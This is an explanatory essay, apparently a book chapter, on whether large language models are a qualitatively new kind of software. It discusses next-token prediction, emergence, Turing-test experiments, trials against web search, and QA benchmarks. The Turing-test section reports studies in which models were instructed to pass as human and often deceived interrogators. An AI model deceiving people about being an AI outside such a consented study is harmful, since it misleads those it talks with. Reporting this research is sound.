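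−log₂ P(the token that actually came next)

Suppose the novel has eight suspects. A model that assigns them equal probabilities gives the culprit 1/8 and receives a penalty of 3 bits. If it uses the clues to narrow the suspects to two, the culprit's probability rises to 1/2 and the penalty falls to 1 bit. Using the clues lowers the penalty, so nobody has to program the model to use them.

Sutskever goes further in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that a model can predict text well only if it understands "the underlying reality" that produced it. To predict what people write, in his view, a model has to work out something about their thoughts and feelings. He also expects that such a model could extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone in its training text would behave, so learning by imitation need not limit it to human ability.

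Some mathematical results support the claim that training on next-token prediction does not set a low limit on what a model can do. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently. It also proves that minimising the next-token penalty leads to a model whose text a test with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the training text. These proofs concern what such predictors can represent and what they output, but do not establish what a particular LLM has learned or how it produces its text.

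### The objection to "just autocomplete"

On this view, people who call an LLM "just autocomplete" confuse the goal of its training with what the training produced. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Likewise, training adjusts a network until it predicts tokens well, but the network can make those predictions using any calculation that works.

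Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the related mistake of arguing that a system cannot have an ability because a less flattering description of it is also true. A piano, for example, is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. They allow that the argument would work if it came with evidence that a system fitting the description cannot have the ability.

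In *Wet Bags of Atoms Teaching Sand to Think* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia grants that LLMs predict tokens but argues that knowing this does little to explain what they can do. He compares it to describing his reader as "just" a collection of atoms, which is also accurate but doesn't explain what a person can do. Turner draws on the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 paper "More Is Different" for the idea that complex systems need concepts of their own.

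These analogies refute a bad inference, but they give no reason to think that LLMs in particular are capable. A phone keyboard from 2010 is also made of atoms, and anyone who called its predictive text "just counting" would have been right about its limits. The evidence Millière and Buckner ask for exists in that case, because an n-gram model cannot use words outside its short context and so cannot follow clues through a novel. Critics of LLMs need a comparable argument. Bender and her colleagues offer one, that a model trained on form alone has no access to meaning, and the piano analogy does not refute it.

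### Whether broad training only looks like generality

Defenders of continuity can reply that GPT-3 had so much text to learn from that few tasks were really new to it. Millière and Buckner discuss an extreme version of this worry. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, whose programmers had stored a sensible reply to anything a questioner might type. It would converse like a person just by looking up replies, and most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Millière and Buckner think LLMs are more than Blockheads, but they recommend treating "it is a Blockhead" as the default hypothesis and seeing whether evidence can refute it, partly because neural networks can memorise the answers to millions of randomly labelled items.

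OpenAI's researchers tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They found, for instance, 132 items from a well-known test of ambiguous pronouns in the training text. When they scored GPT-3 again on only the questions without detectable overlap, most results hardly changed.

Arithmetic offers a closer test of whether GPT-3 memorized its answers. Brown and colleagues gave it 2,000 additions of two numbers below 1,000, and it got 80.2% right. When they searched the training text for those 2,000 problems, they found 17. They looked for only two ways of writing a sum, so the text probably contained more, but it would have to contain nearly a hundred times as many for memory to explain the score. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers also came from failing to carry a 1, which is a mistake in calculating.

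But GPT-3 had not learned the method taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit additions and below 10% on five-digit ones. If it had used one procedure with the same chance of error at each digit, its 80% accuracy on three-digit additions would imply about 69% on five-digit ones. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens may explain some of the errors, since it reads "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41". Whatever the cause, it did better on the short sums that are more common in ordinary text, as we would expect if the continuity view were right.

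Brown and colleagues raise a subtler form of the reply themselves. The examples in a prompt may only help the model recognise a task it learned in pretraining, without teaching it anything new. They think this must be true of translation, because nobody could learn French from a few dozen sentence pairs, and about 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English. Unscrambling words and using invented ones look more like new learning, though the researchers could not be certain.

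This reply weakens the claim that LLMs learn new skills on the spot. It weakens the claim about generality less, because no earlier program could hold so many skills and select the right one from a sentence or two of plain English.

### Whether good prediction requires understanding

Sutskever's argument is about a very good predictor, but actual models may reach a low average penalty by easier means. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that easy cases are more common than hard ones. Even a simple n-gram model can complete "Humpty" or "Once upon a", which is why a mediocre model is still useful for keyboard suggestions. But he adds that hard cases also come up often, and that if they didn't, people could let autocomplete write all their emails.

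The detective story shows how small the reward for understanding can be. If a novel has 100,000 tokens and the model's penalty averages 3 bits per token, the total is 300,000 bits. Narrowing eight suspects to two reduces that total by only 2 bits. A model could gain far more by improving slightly at punctuation. Brown and colleagues listed this as a weakness of their own method, since its training objective gives every token the same weight, however important it is. These small reductions do add up over millions of documents in which somebody reasons from evidence to a conclusion, but it is hard to assume that training will always find the deeper solution when each reduction is so small.

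A model can also name the culprit without following the clues. It may have read reviews that give the ending away, or have learned to pick the most helpful character. Similarly, it can answer a small sum without calculating. *Next token prediction is a misleading term*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "Nine plus nine makes" as its example and concedes that memorising the answer would be enough. Some participants at the 2020 workshop thought language models were bound to rely on shortcuts like these. Another suggested that a large enough body of text contains natural experiments, from which a model could learn about cause and effect much as economists do.

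When Sutskever gave his example, no one could have tried it on GPT-3 with a whole novel, because the model could take in only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Current models can take in the entire book.

### What evidence would decide the matter

A fair form of the detective test would use two versions of a novel written after the model was trained, with the same characters and style but a few clues changed to point to different culprits. If the model's probabilities shifted from one suspect to the other, it would be using the clues; if they hardly moved, it would be relying on genre conventions. The equivalent test for arithmetic is to change the numbers in a problem, or use much longer ones, and see whether the model stays accurate.

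Researchers can also control the training text completely by inventing a small language. In one such test, SCAN, a network learns to turn commands into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. It is then tested on combinations left out of its training. Millière and Buckner report that early neural networks did much worse on the new combinations, while later transformers achieved good to perfect scores, often after changes to their design or training data. These results suggest that neural networks can recombine what they have learned, but they don't show that an LLM trained on the web does so when it answers a particular question.

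Proponents of a qualitative change disagree about whether success on such tests would be enough. Agüera y Arcas thinks it could be, because he regards two functions as equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. Millière and Buckner want to know how the model gets its answers, since Blockhead would pass all of these tests. They look to experiments that identify what a trained model represents internally, alter that representation, and check whether the answers change to match.

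## The view that they have new abilities but not a new kind of intelligence

Other researchers accept that LLMs have new abilities but doubt that these amount to intelligence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) defend this position in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, using ideas from the study of complex systems. Like Millière and Buckner, they think that judging a model requires knowing how it produces its answers.

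### "More is different"

They start from an argument about physics. All ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but Anderson argued in *More Is Different* (1972) that this does not mean anyone can use those laws to work out how large collections of particles behave. Physicists knew every law needed to explain superconductivity, in which a cold metal carries current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it. Anderson held that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity and that scientists need new concepts to understand them.

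Krakauer and colleagues use "emergence" to mean, at a minimum, that a new, shorter description of a system can leave out most of the detail and still predict what the system will do. For example, tracking a gram of water molecule by molecule would take about 2 × 10²³ numbers, six for the position and momentum of each molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the water's flow from a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure.

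This definition does not require a sudden change. In *Emergence* (2025), McKenzie reviews examples from physics to sociology and finds that nobody has shown a sudden change to be necessary or sufficient for emergence. LLM researchers often use "emergent" differently. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as a related but distinct meaning.

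### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold where there is emergence.

| Condition | What happens | Example outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Many molecules together behave as a fluid |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly into a state that needs a new description | Water boils |
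| Compression | The system forms a compact internal summary and uses it | The senses encode the regular features of sights and smells |
| Novel bases | The system finds a few building blocks that it can combine to represent much more | Some cells in the visual system respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings |
| Generalisation | What the system learned on one task helps with different ones | The brain also uses its spatial maps for information that isn't spatial |

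They also distinguish systems by where their complexity comes from. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms interact. A "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or an LLM, gets its structure from complicated surroundings.

Emergence is harder to establish in an LLM because its training text already describes much of the world, and training adjusts every parameter to fit that text. The model's abilities are less surprising the more the text contains. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that language may even act as a programming language, so that training in effect programs the model to do arithmetic without anyone intending it.

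Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence, as flocks of birds do. Each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays near them, and the flock steers around obstacles. Scientists can describe both what the flock does and the local rules that produce it, whereas a benchmark score measures only what an LLM does.

### How language models measure up

The best-known evidence for scaling and criticality is the kind of jump seen in GPT-3's three-digit addition. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that this resembles water boiling, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of an LLM covers billions of interacting parameters and a huge amount of text. The improvement may also look gradual when the answers are scored differently. Even a real jump could have an ordinary explanation, since a program missing its last few lines may fail completely and then work as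 soon as someone adds them.

Krakauer and colleagues find changes inside a network more persuasive. Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard studied a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images, and found that the statistical pattern of its weights changed at the same point as its performance. Krakauer's group accepts this as an emergent capability, though the network was not an LLM. Among language models, they single out work by Angelica Chen and colleagues, in which a model's error fell sharply as the model acquired an internal representation of syntax.

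Their best candidate for compression is a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and seemed to form an internal picture of the board. They were not sure that the picture was compact or that the model relied on it. They also say researchers know relatively little about whether LLMs have novel bases.

Generalisation is hard to judge because developers rarely disclose their training data, so an apparently general ability may come from memorisation or a shortcut. Some abilities that researchers had called emergent later turned out to be fragile. However, LLMs trained on language have predicted, without further training, how numerical series from physical systems would continue.

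Krakauer and colleagues therefore call the evidence provocative but incomplete. Since their paper appeared in September 2025, researchers have found more of the internal evidence they asked for. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appeared during training when a model learned particular attention patterns. When the researchers copied those patterns into an earlier version of the model, it gained the ability sooner. This identifies a cause inside the network, but it does not show that the model uses one compact idea for many different tasks, as Krakauer and colleagues would expect of intelligence.

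### The case that emergence is already established

Havlík (2025), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the abilities of LLMs must be emergent. The paper gives the example of a network that has learned to recognise cats. No single neuron or layer has this ability, and nobody can derive it from the arithmetic that each neuron performs. The only way to find out what such a network will be able to do is to train it.

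Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which McKenzie describes, shows the same difficulty in a much simpler system. Red and blue residents live on a square grid with some vacant squares, and they move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even if everyone wants just 30% of their neighbours to be like them, the grid ends up highly segregated. Schelling found this result, which surprised many people, by moving pieces around a checkerboard by hand.

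Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that a jump on a graph cannot define emergence and that what happens inside the network matters. Beyond that, Havlík requires only that an ability belong to the whole network and that nobody can deduce it from the parts. Krakauer and colleagues also require a shorter description that predicts the network's behaviour. Schelling's model meets both sets of requirements, since "segregated neighbourhoods" summarises the result without listing every resident. If researchers never found such a summary for an LLM, Krakauer and colleagues would have no grounds for calling its abilities emergent, but Havlík would still call them emergent.

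Havlík's definition is easier to satisfy, but it doesn't separate LLMs from earlier neural networks. Networks that recognised cats years before ChatGPT would qualify, and so would the LSTM in Smart Compose. If Havlík is right, emergence distinguishes neural networks, including LLMs, from hand-written programs such as ELIZA.

### Calculators and mathematicians

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even if all these abilities were emergent, that would not be enough to make LLMs intelligent. They compare LLMs to a pocket calculator, which contains many efficient methods for arithmetic and beats any person at it. The calculator cannot draw an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. Gifted mathematicians can do both, though they are often poor at arithmetic.

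Their model of intelligence is the discovery that one idea covers many cases. The gravitational force between two masses and the electric force between two charges follow the same pattern:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F = k q₁q₂ / r²

Gravity and the electric force between two charges both fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. Someone who understands the formula for gravity can adapt it to electricity by replacing the masses with charges and changing the constant. Krakauer and colleagues call this doing "more with less". A system that needs a new method for every new problem does "more with more", however many problems it solves.

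Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Both species could learn by trial and error which set applied, and groups of neurons in the hippocampus came to represent the difference. People who received a verbal explanation formed the same neural pattern in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this kind of change in an LLM.

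In-context learning looks like a counterexample, because a prompt can immediately change how an LLM handles a task. To settle this, researchers would have to check whether the prompt produces the same internal organisation that long training would.

Mitchell has since described AI as a kind of intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human cognitive mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. Mitchell suggests adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals.

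### Whether "more with less" is a fair test

Many people would fail Krakauer and colleagues' test of intelligence much of the time. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies to them with evidence that human expertise is mostly a store of specialised patterns. In one experiment, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. Only 3 of 15 people found the parallel solution, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

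Experts are not necessarily better than other people outside familiar conditions. Radiologists were no better than others at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. Garry Kasparov once beat an opponent 4–0 at chess, but a month later, when both had computers to calculate tactics, they drew 3–3. Kilov concludes that if we call such expertise intelligent, we should say the same of an AI system made up of millions of narrow specialists.

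The fortress experiments also offer some support to the other side. When researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the tumour problem in one experiment, and 76% found a full or partial solution in another. With a short instruction, most participants could apply an idea from warfare to medicine, which is the ability Krakauer and colleagues emphasise. Kilov also accepts that the inverse square law is a case of "more with less". His evidence that people do not often think this way unprompted does not show that they can't.

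Whether an LLM passes depends partly on whether we count what went into training it or only what each additional task requires. At 250 words a minute, a person reading without a break would need about 85,000 years to get through the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1, which is certainly "more with more". But once trained, an LLM does a great deal with very little for each additional task. Its user may need to supply only a sentence or a few examples, while Watson's engineers would have had to build new components.

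"More with less" is a proposed test of intelligence. It is the wrong test of whether LLMs are a new kind of software, because a program can be new without being intelligent. ELIZA also fails it, but that does not make ELIZA and an LLM the same kind of program.

### When a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind

Anderson ends with Marx's remark that quantitative differences become qualitative ones, and with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says that the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money.

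In chemistry, a difference of degree can become a difference in kind. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen can pass through the base, turning the pyramid inside out, and does so about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed flipping at a measurable rate in the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride, although in theory it should happen eventually. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, so it has a permanent left- or right-handed form. All these molecules obey the same physical laws.

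A large difference in performance is not always a difference in kind. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), David Krakauer and Christopher Kempes note that the fastest car could cover a marathon course in about 12 minutes, ten times faster than the record holder, Sebastian Sawe. Nobody would call the car a better runner, because a marathon tests how far a person can push the body, which a car doesn't do at any speed.

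The two cases differ because extra weight slows the flipping that prevents a molecule from having a fixed form, while extra speed doesn't affect whether a car is running. More of something can produce a new kind only if the feature that defines the kind depends on the amount. Anderson doubted any useful parallel between complexity in physics and in culture or biology, so the molecules illustrate a possibility but are not evidence about LLMs.

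Software might count as a new kind if it can take on tasks its makers did not plan for, given a description in ordinary language. This ability depends on how many things the software can do. A program with five functions can list them in a menu, but a menu is impractical for a program that can attempt most of what people do with text. By this criterion, LLMs differ enough in degree from earlier software to be a different kind.

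Krakauer and colleagues can accept that LLMs have new abilities without calling them intelligent, because they take intelligence to mean doing "more with less", and gaining abilities does not imply that. Their position would be hard to defend if larger networks turned out to handle more tasks by reusing a small number of general ideas, because scale would then be producing intelligence in their sense. They write that they do not know which abilities LLMs can gain just by getting larger and which require a change in the network's internal structure.

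## Language models tested against older chatbots, search engines and question-answering systems

Researchers can compare an LLM with an older program by giving both the same job, without first settling what intelligence is. They have done this with chatbots, search engines and question-answering systems. LLMs often do better, but the result depends a great deal on their instructions and on who is using them. Older software still has some advantages.

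### Turing tests

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used this game to test three LLMs and ELIZA, the therapist program from the 1960s.

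Each interrogator chatted with another participant and a program in side-by-side windows, and had up to five minutes to decide which was which. In total, 126 students and 158 people recruited online completed 1,023 games. A program's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. If interrogators could not tell the two apart, the rate would be about 50%.

The LLMs received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. These are the win rates, as percentages:

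| Program | Prompt | All games | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Minimal | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | None | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person almost three times out of four. If they had been guessing, ELIZA would have won about half its games, but it won far fewer.

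The bottom two rows are more surprising, since GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program almost 60 years older. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, explain that the test measures how well a program fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or avoids fitting their idea of an AI. Interrogators most often justified their choice by the witness's style of writing. They were especially likely to be right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. An LLM that answers in its usual helpful and well-informed manner is therefore easier to identify as an AI. ELIZA is neither helpful nor well informed, and some interrogators judged it to be human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI.

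GPT-4o also had only the minimal prompt in this experiment. In an earlier test with one witness per game, it passed as human 77% of the time with a persona. Its poor score compared with ELIZA's therefore reflects its instructions more than its ability. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

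Few interrogators asked for things that ELIZA cannot do. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so the test covered few of the tasks that people who see a qualitative change have in mind. It did show, however, that a page or so of instructions in ordinary English could give GPT-4.5 a new personality and raise its win rate from 36% to 73%, whereas ELIZA would need a new set of rules to change its personality.

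### Earlier tests, longer tests and a stricter one

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier public online experiment in which instructions mattered just as much. Interrogators talked to one witness at a time and judged ELIZA human in 22% of games. Depending on the prompt, they judged GPT-3.5 human in 5% to 20% of games and GPT-4 in 6% to 49.7%, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA's lead over the best GPT-3.5 prompt is too small to be meaningful, given only 171 games for ELIZA and 79 for that prompt. Still, ChatGPT's reception gave little reason to expect that GPT-3.5, its first model, would only match ELIZA.

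Jones and Bergen later repeated the single-witness test under controlled conditions. Interrogators judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and people 67%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). ELIZA has scored 22% to 23% in three experiments, while the best LLM score rose as the models and the prompts improved.

Five minutes may be too short to detect a program, so for the 2026 paper Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59% of its games with the same persona. Llama won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Among online participants, the win rates for Llama and ELIZA were both about ten percentage points lower than in the shorter games, but Llama still won at least as often as the people it competed with.

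Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result under conditions closer to Turing's paper. They set no time limit and seated the players in separate rooms at a New Zealand university. They also ran the game Turing used to introduce his idea, in which a man tries to pass as a woman. On their reading of Turing, a machine passes if interrogators are no better at spotting it than at spotting the man. Interrogators correctly identified the man and the woman in 16 of 37 games, about what they would get by guessing. When GPT-4-Turbo posed as a person, the interrogators were right in 36 of 37 games.

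Temtsin and colleagues suspect that other researchers' LLMs passed because of time pressure. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to identify the model. But GPT-5 and Llama passed in 15-minute games, and in the New Zealand data the length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator got it right. The model and its prompt are at least as likely an explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its prompt asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slang that worked for GPT-4.5. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other LLMs, but one model with one prompt is weak evidence for that, given how much GPT-4's score changed when only the prompt was different.

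In the largest recent comparison, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests on 37 AI systems, with 1,916 people and 10 AI systems judging whether responses came from a human. The tasks went beyond conversation and included captioning images, associating words and guessing where a person would look in a picture, so ELIZA could not have attempted most of them.

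### Trials of LLMs against web search

Comparing an LLM with a search engine is harder because a search engine leaves part of the work to its user. The fairest method is to give people the same problem, randomly assign them to one tool or the other, and compare their results.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between two SUVs for a delivery business in each of five decisions. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used a search engine that returned links. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences, so people in that group could ask for the whole comparison in one question.

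LLM users took 1.6 minutes per decision, compared with 3.4 for search users. On the first four decisions, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. The researchers chose the fifth pair of cars because the model tended to make an error about one of them, giving its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that decision, 93% of search users picked the right car, but only 47% of LLM users did.

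None of the people who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was oddly small for such a large car. Afterwards they rated their tool as reliable as search users rated theirs, and they enjoyed using it more. A list of links offers some protection against such mistakes because users see several sources and can notice when they disagree.

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red when the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult decision, accuracy rose from 26% without colours to 53% with them, and to 58% when the more probable measurements were also coloured green. The model's probabilities were therefore useful for warning users about doubtful figures, but ordinary chat windows don't show them.

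Later trials used stronger models, with mixed results. Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, gave 97 adults in Queensland questions about finding and paying for health services. Those who used Microsoft Copilot, which combines an LLM with a search engine, scored 68.2% on average, and those who used Google scored 65.9%. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. In one, 84% of them named the right service for arranging care for an older person, compared with 58% of Google users. The trial was too small to show whether the tools differed on the other six tasks. Google users were nevertheless more willing to keep using their tool than Copilot users were.

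The largest of these trials has the least encouraging result for LLMs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain short descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and how urgently they should get help. Three groups each used a different 2024 model. The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

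When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without an LLM as in the groups with one. All four groups were about equally accurate at judging urgency, and most people in each group got it wrong.

The conversations show where the models' advantage disappeared. Users often left out symptoms, and the first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely. A relevant condition came up in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many users left it out of their answer. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the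 other to lie down in a dark room.

Users with more training may get more out of an LLM's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 medical students worked through cases of joint and autoimmune disease. Students with an LLM ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the control group. The trial was designed to test the benefit of having an LLM, not to compare LLMs with web search.

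### What people learn from each

Search engines may serve people better than LLMs when they want to learn about a subject rather than get an answer. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) summarises seven experiments by Melumad and Yun, with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from an LLM's summary gained shallower knowledge than people who used web links, even when the main facts were the same.

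Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 other people rated this advice without knowing how the writers had done their research. They found the advice based on LLM answers less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Yun's explanation, in an article from New Mexico State University (NMSU), is that people using a search engine have to pose queries, compare sources and combine the results, while an LLM does this for them.

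This explanation also fits the car trial. LLM users took half as long because they skipped comparing sources, which is also how they would have caught the error. The models in these trials are now old, and better ones will give fewer wrong figures. But people who use a more accurate model still get no more practice comparing sources, so the effect on learning could persist even as errors become rarer.

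### Question-answering benchmarks

Benchmarks compare systems without involving users. TriviaQA, a collection of questions written by quiz enthusiasts, has been used to test several generations of software. When Joshi, Choi and colleagues released it in 2017, they gave programs documents likely to contain the answer and asked them to find it. A classifier using hand-designed features got 23% right, a neural network 40% and people about 80%. In 2020, GPT-3 reached 71% without any documents, narrowly beating a system that searched for the answers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a score of 82.7% for Llama 3.1 405B, also without documents.

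The rules changed along the way, so these scores do not form a single ranking, but the improvement is still clear. In 2017, programs did badly even when given the relevant pages, and seven years later a model did better using only its parameters.

The results were different on Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google. The same search system easily beat GPT-3 on this benchmark. With fewer than a billion parameters, it scored 44.5%, higher than even Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 41.5% in DeepSeek's tests. The scoring accepts only certain wordings, which somewhat helped the search system because its developers had trained it on thousands of answers from the same benchmark. But its score also shows that a searchable store of text can greatly improve a small network's performance.

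OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) isolates the effect of search more cleanly. It has 4,326 short factual questions, each of which GPT-4 got wrong at least once while the test was being written. GPT-4o answered 38% of them correctly without search. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% correctly. For obscure facts, access to a search index helped more than any improvement in the models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

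### Returning nothing

A search engine can also show the user that it has no match. Suppose an engine searches the four short documents from the first section and returns only those that contain every word of the query. For "nurse sorrow", it finds documents 1 and 4 in the row for "nurse" and document 2 in the row for "sorrow". No document is in both rows, so it returns nothing, and the user can be certain that the collection contains no match. Web search engines, however, usually offer partial matches instead of an empty page. When an engine does return a document, the user can open it and see who wrote it, though the document may be wrong.

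An LLM has no equivalent of the empty row, because its probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so there is always something to write next. "I don't know" is one of many possible continuations, and post-training determines how likely the model is to produce it. Older question-answering systems could also decline to answer, as Watson did when its confidence was low.

Current models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a share of the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A month later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

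Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59%, the first answers 236 of the remaining 400 incorrectly and declines 164. At a rate of 4%, the second answers 16 incorrectly and declines 384. The models are equally accurate, but someone who relies on the second will be misled far less often. The rate does not measure knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. But it does show that predicting the next token need not lead to frequent guessing.

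### What people use language models for

People use ChatGPT mostly for things other than looking up information, which suggests that LLMs are not simply better search engines. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. By mid-2025, about 24% of messages were requests for information, up from 14% a year earlier. They call this use a very close substitute for web search. Another 29% or so asked for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, and about 24% concerned writing.

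The share of messages that resembles search is therefore about a quarter if only requests for information count, and just over half if all practical guidance counts too. People used search engines for advice before ChatGPT, but they got a page written for a general audience, while an LLM can respond to the details of their situation. Writing requests have no counterpart in a search engine. About two-thirds of them asked ChatGPT to change text that the user supplied, for instance by editing or translating it.

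Political conversations with AI show the same mixture of tasks a search engine could do, such as finding a form, and tasks it could not, such as filling one in. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that seeking information, writing and processing documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in these conversations. Much of this is help with forms and official institutions, and little of it is campaigning.

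Researchers know less about how using LLMs affects people's other online habits. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Search* that most studies have relied on controlled experiments or records from a single platform, which cannot show how LLM users move around the rest of the web.

### Language models that use search engines

LLMs and search engines now often work together, and the LLM's output can determine when a search is run. An early example is OpenAI's WebGPT, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described in 2021. They trained GPT-3 to operate a text-only browser by writing commands. The model could send a query to Bing, open a result, scroll, search within the page and save a quotation. A separate program carried out each command and placed the result in the model's prompt, and the model predicted the next command. When it had enough material, it wrote an answer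 with references. On questions from Reddit, people preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

Microsoft and Google announced search products that used LLMs in February 2023. Spatharioti and colleagues illustrate the change for users with a question about the cargo space of a 2020 Jeep Wrangler. Bing's ordinary search returned advertisements, links and a highlighted extract from one page. Its chat version wrote a reply in full sentences, based on a summary of several pages.

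Search gives an LLM newer information and lets the user check its sources. But an answer may cite a page that does not support it, and links at the bottom of a fluent reply are easier to ignore than a page of search results. Command R+, one of the three models in the medical trial, searched the web before it answered, yet its users named relevant conditions less often than people who did their own searching. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes students who instead use an LLM to clarify a problem and suggest search terms, then confirm the facts with a search engine.

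In all these arrangements, the index still finds the documents much as it did before LLMs. The LLM takes over some of the user's work by choosing the query, reading the results and putting together an answer. No earlier search engine could do this for questions on almost any subject.

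## What older prediction methods achieve with as much text

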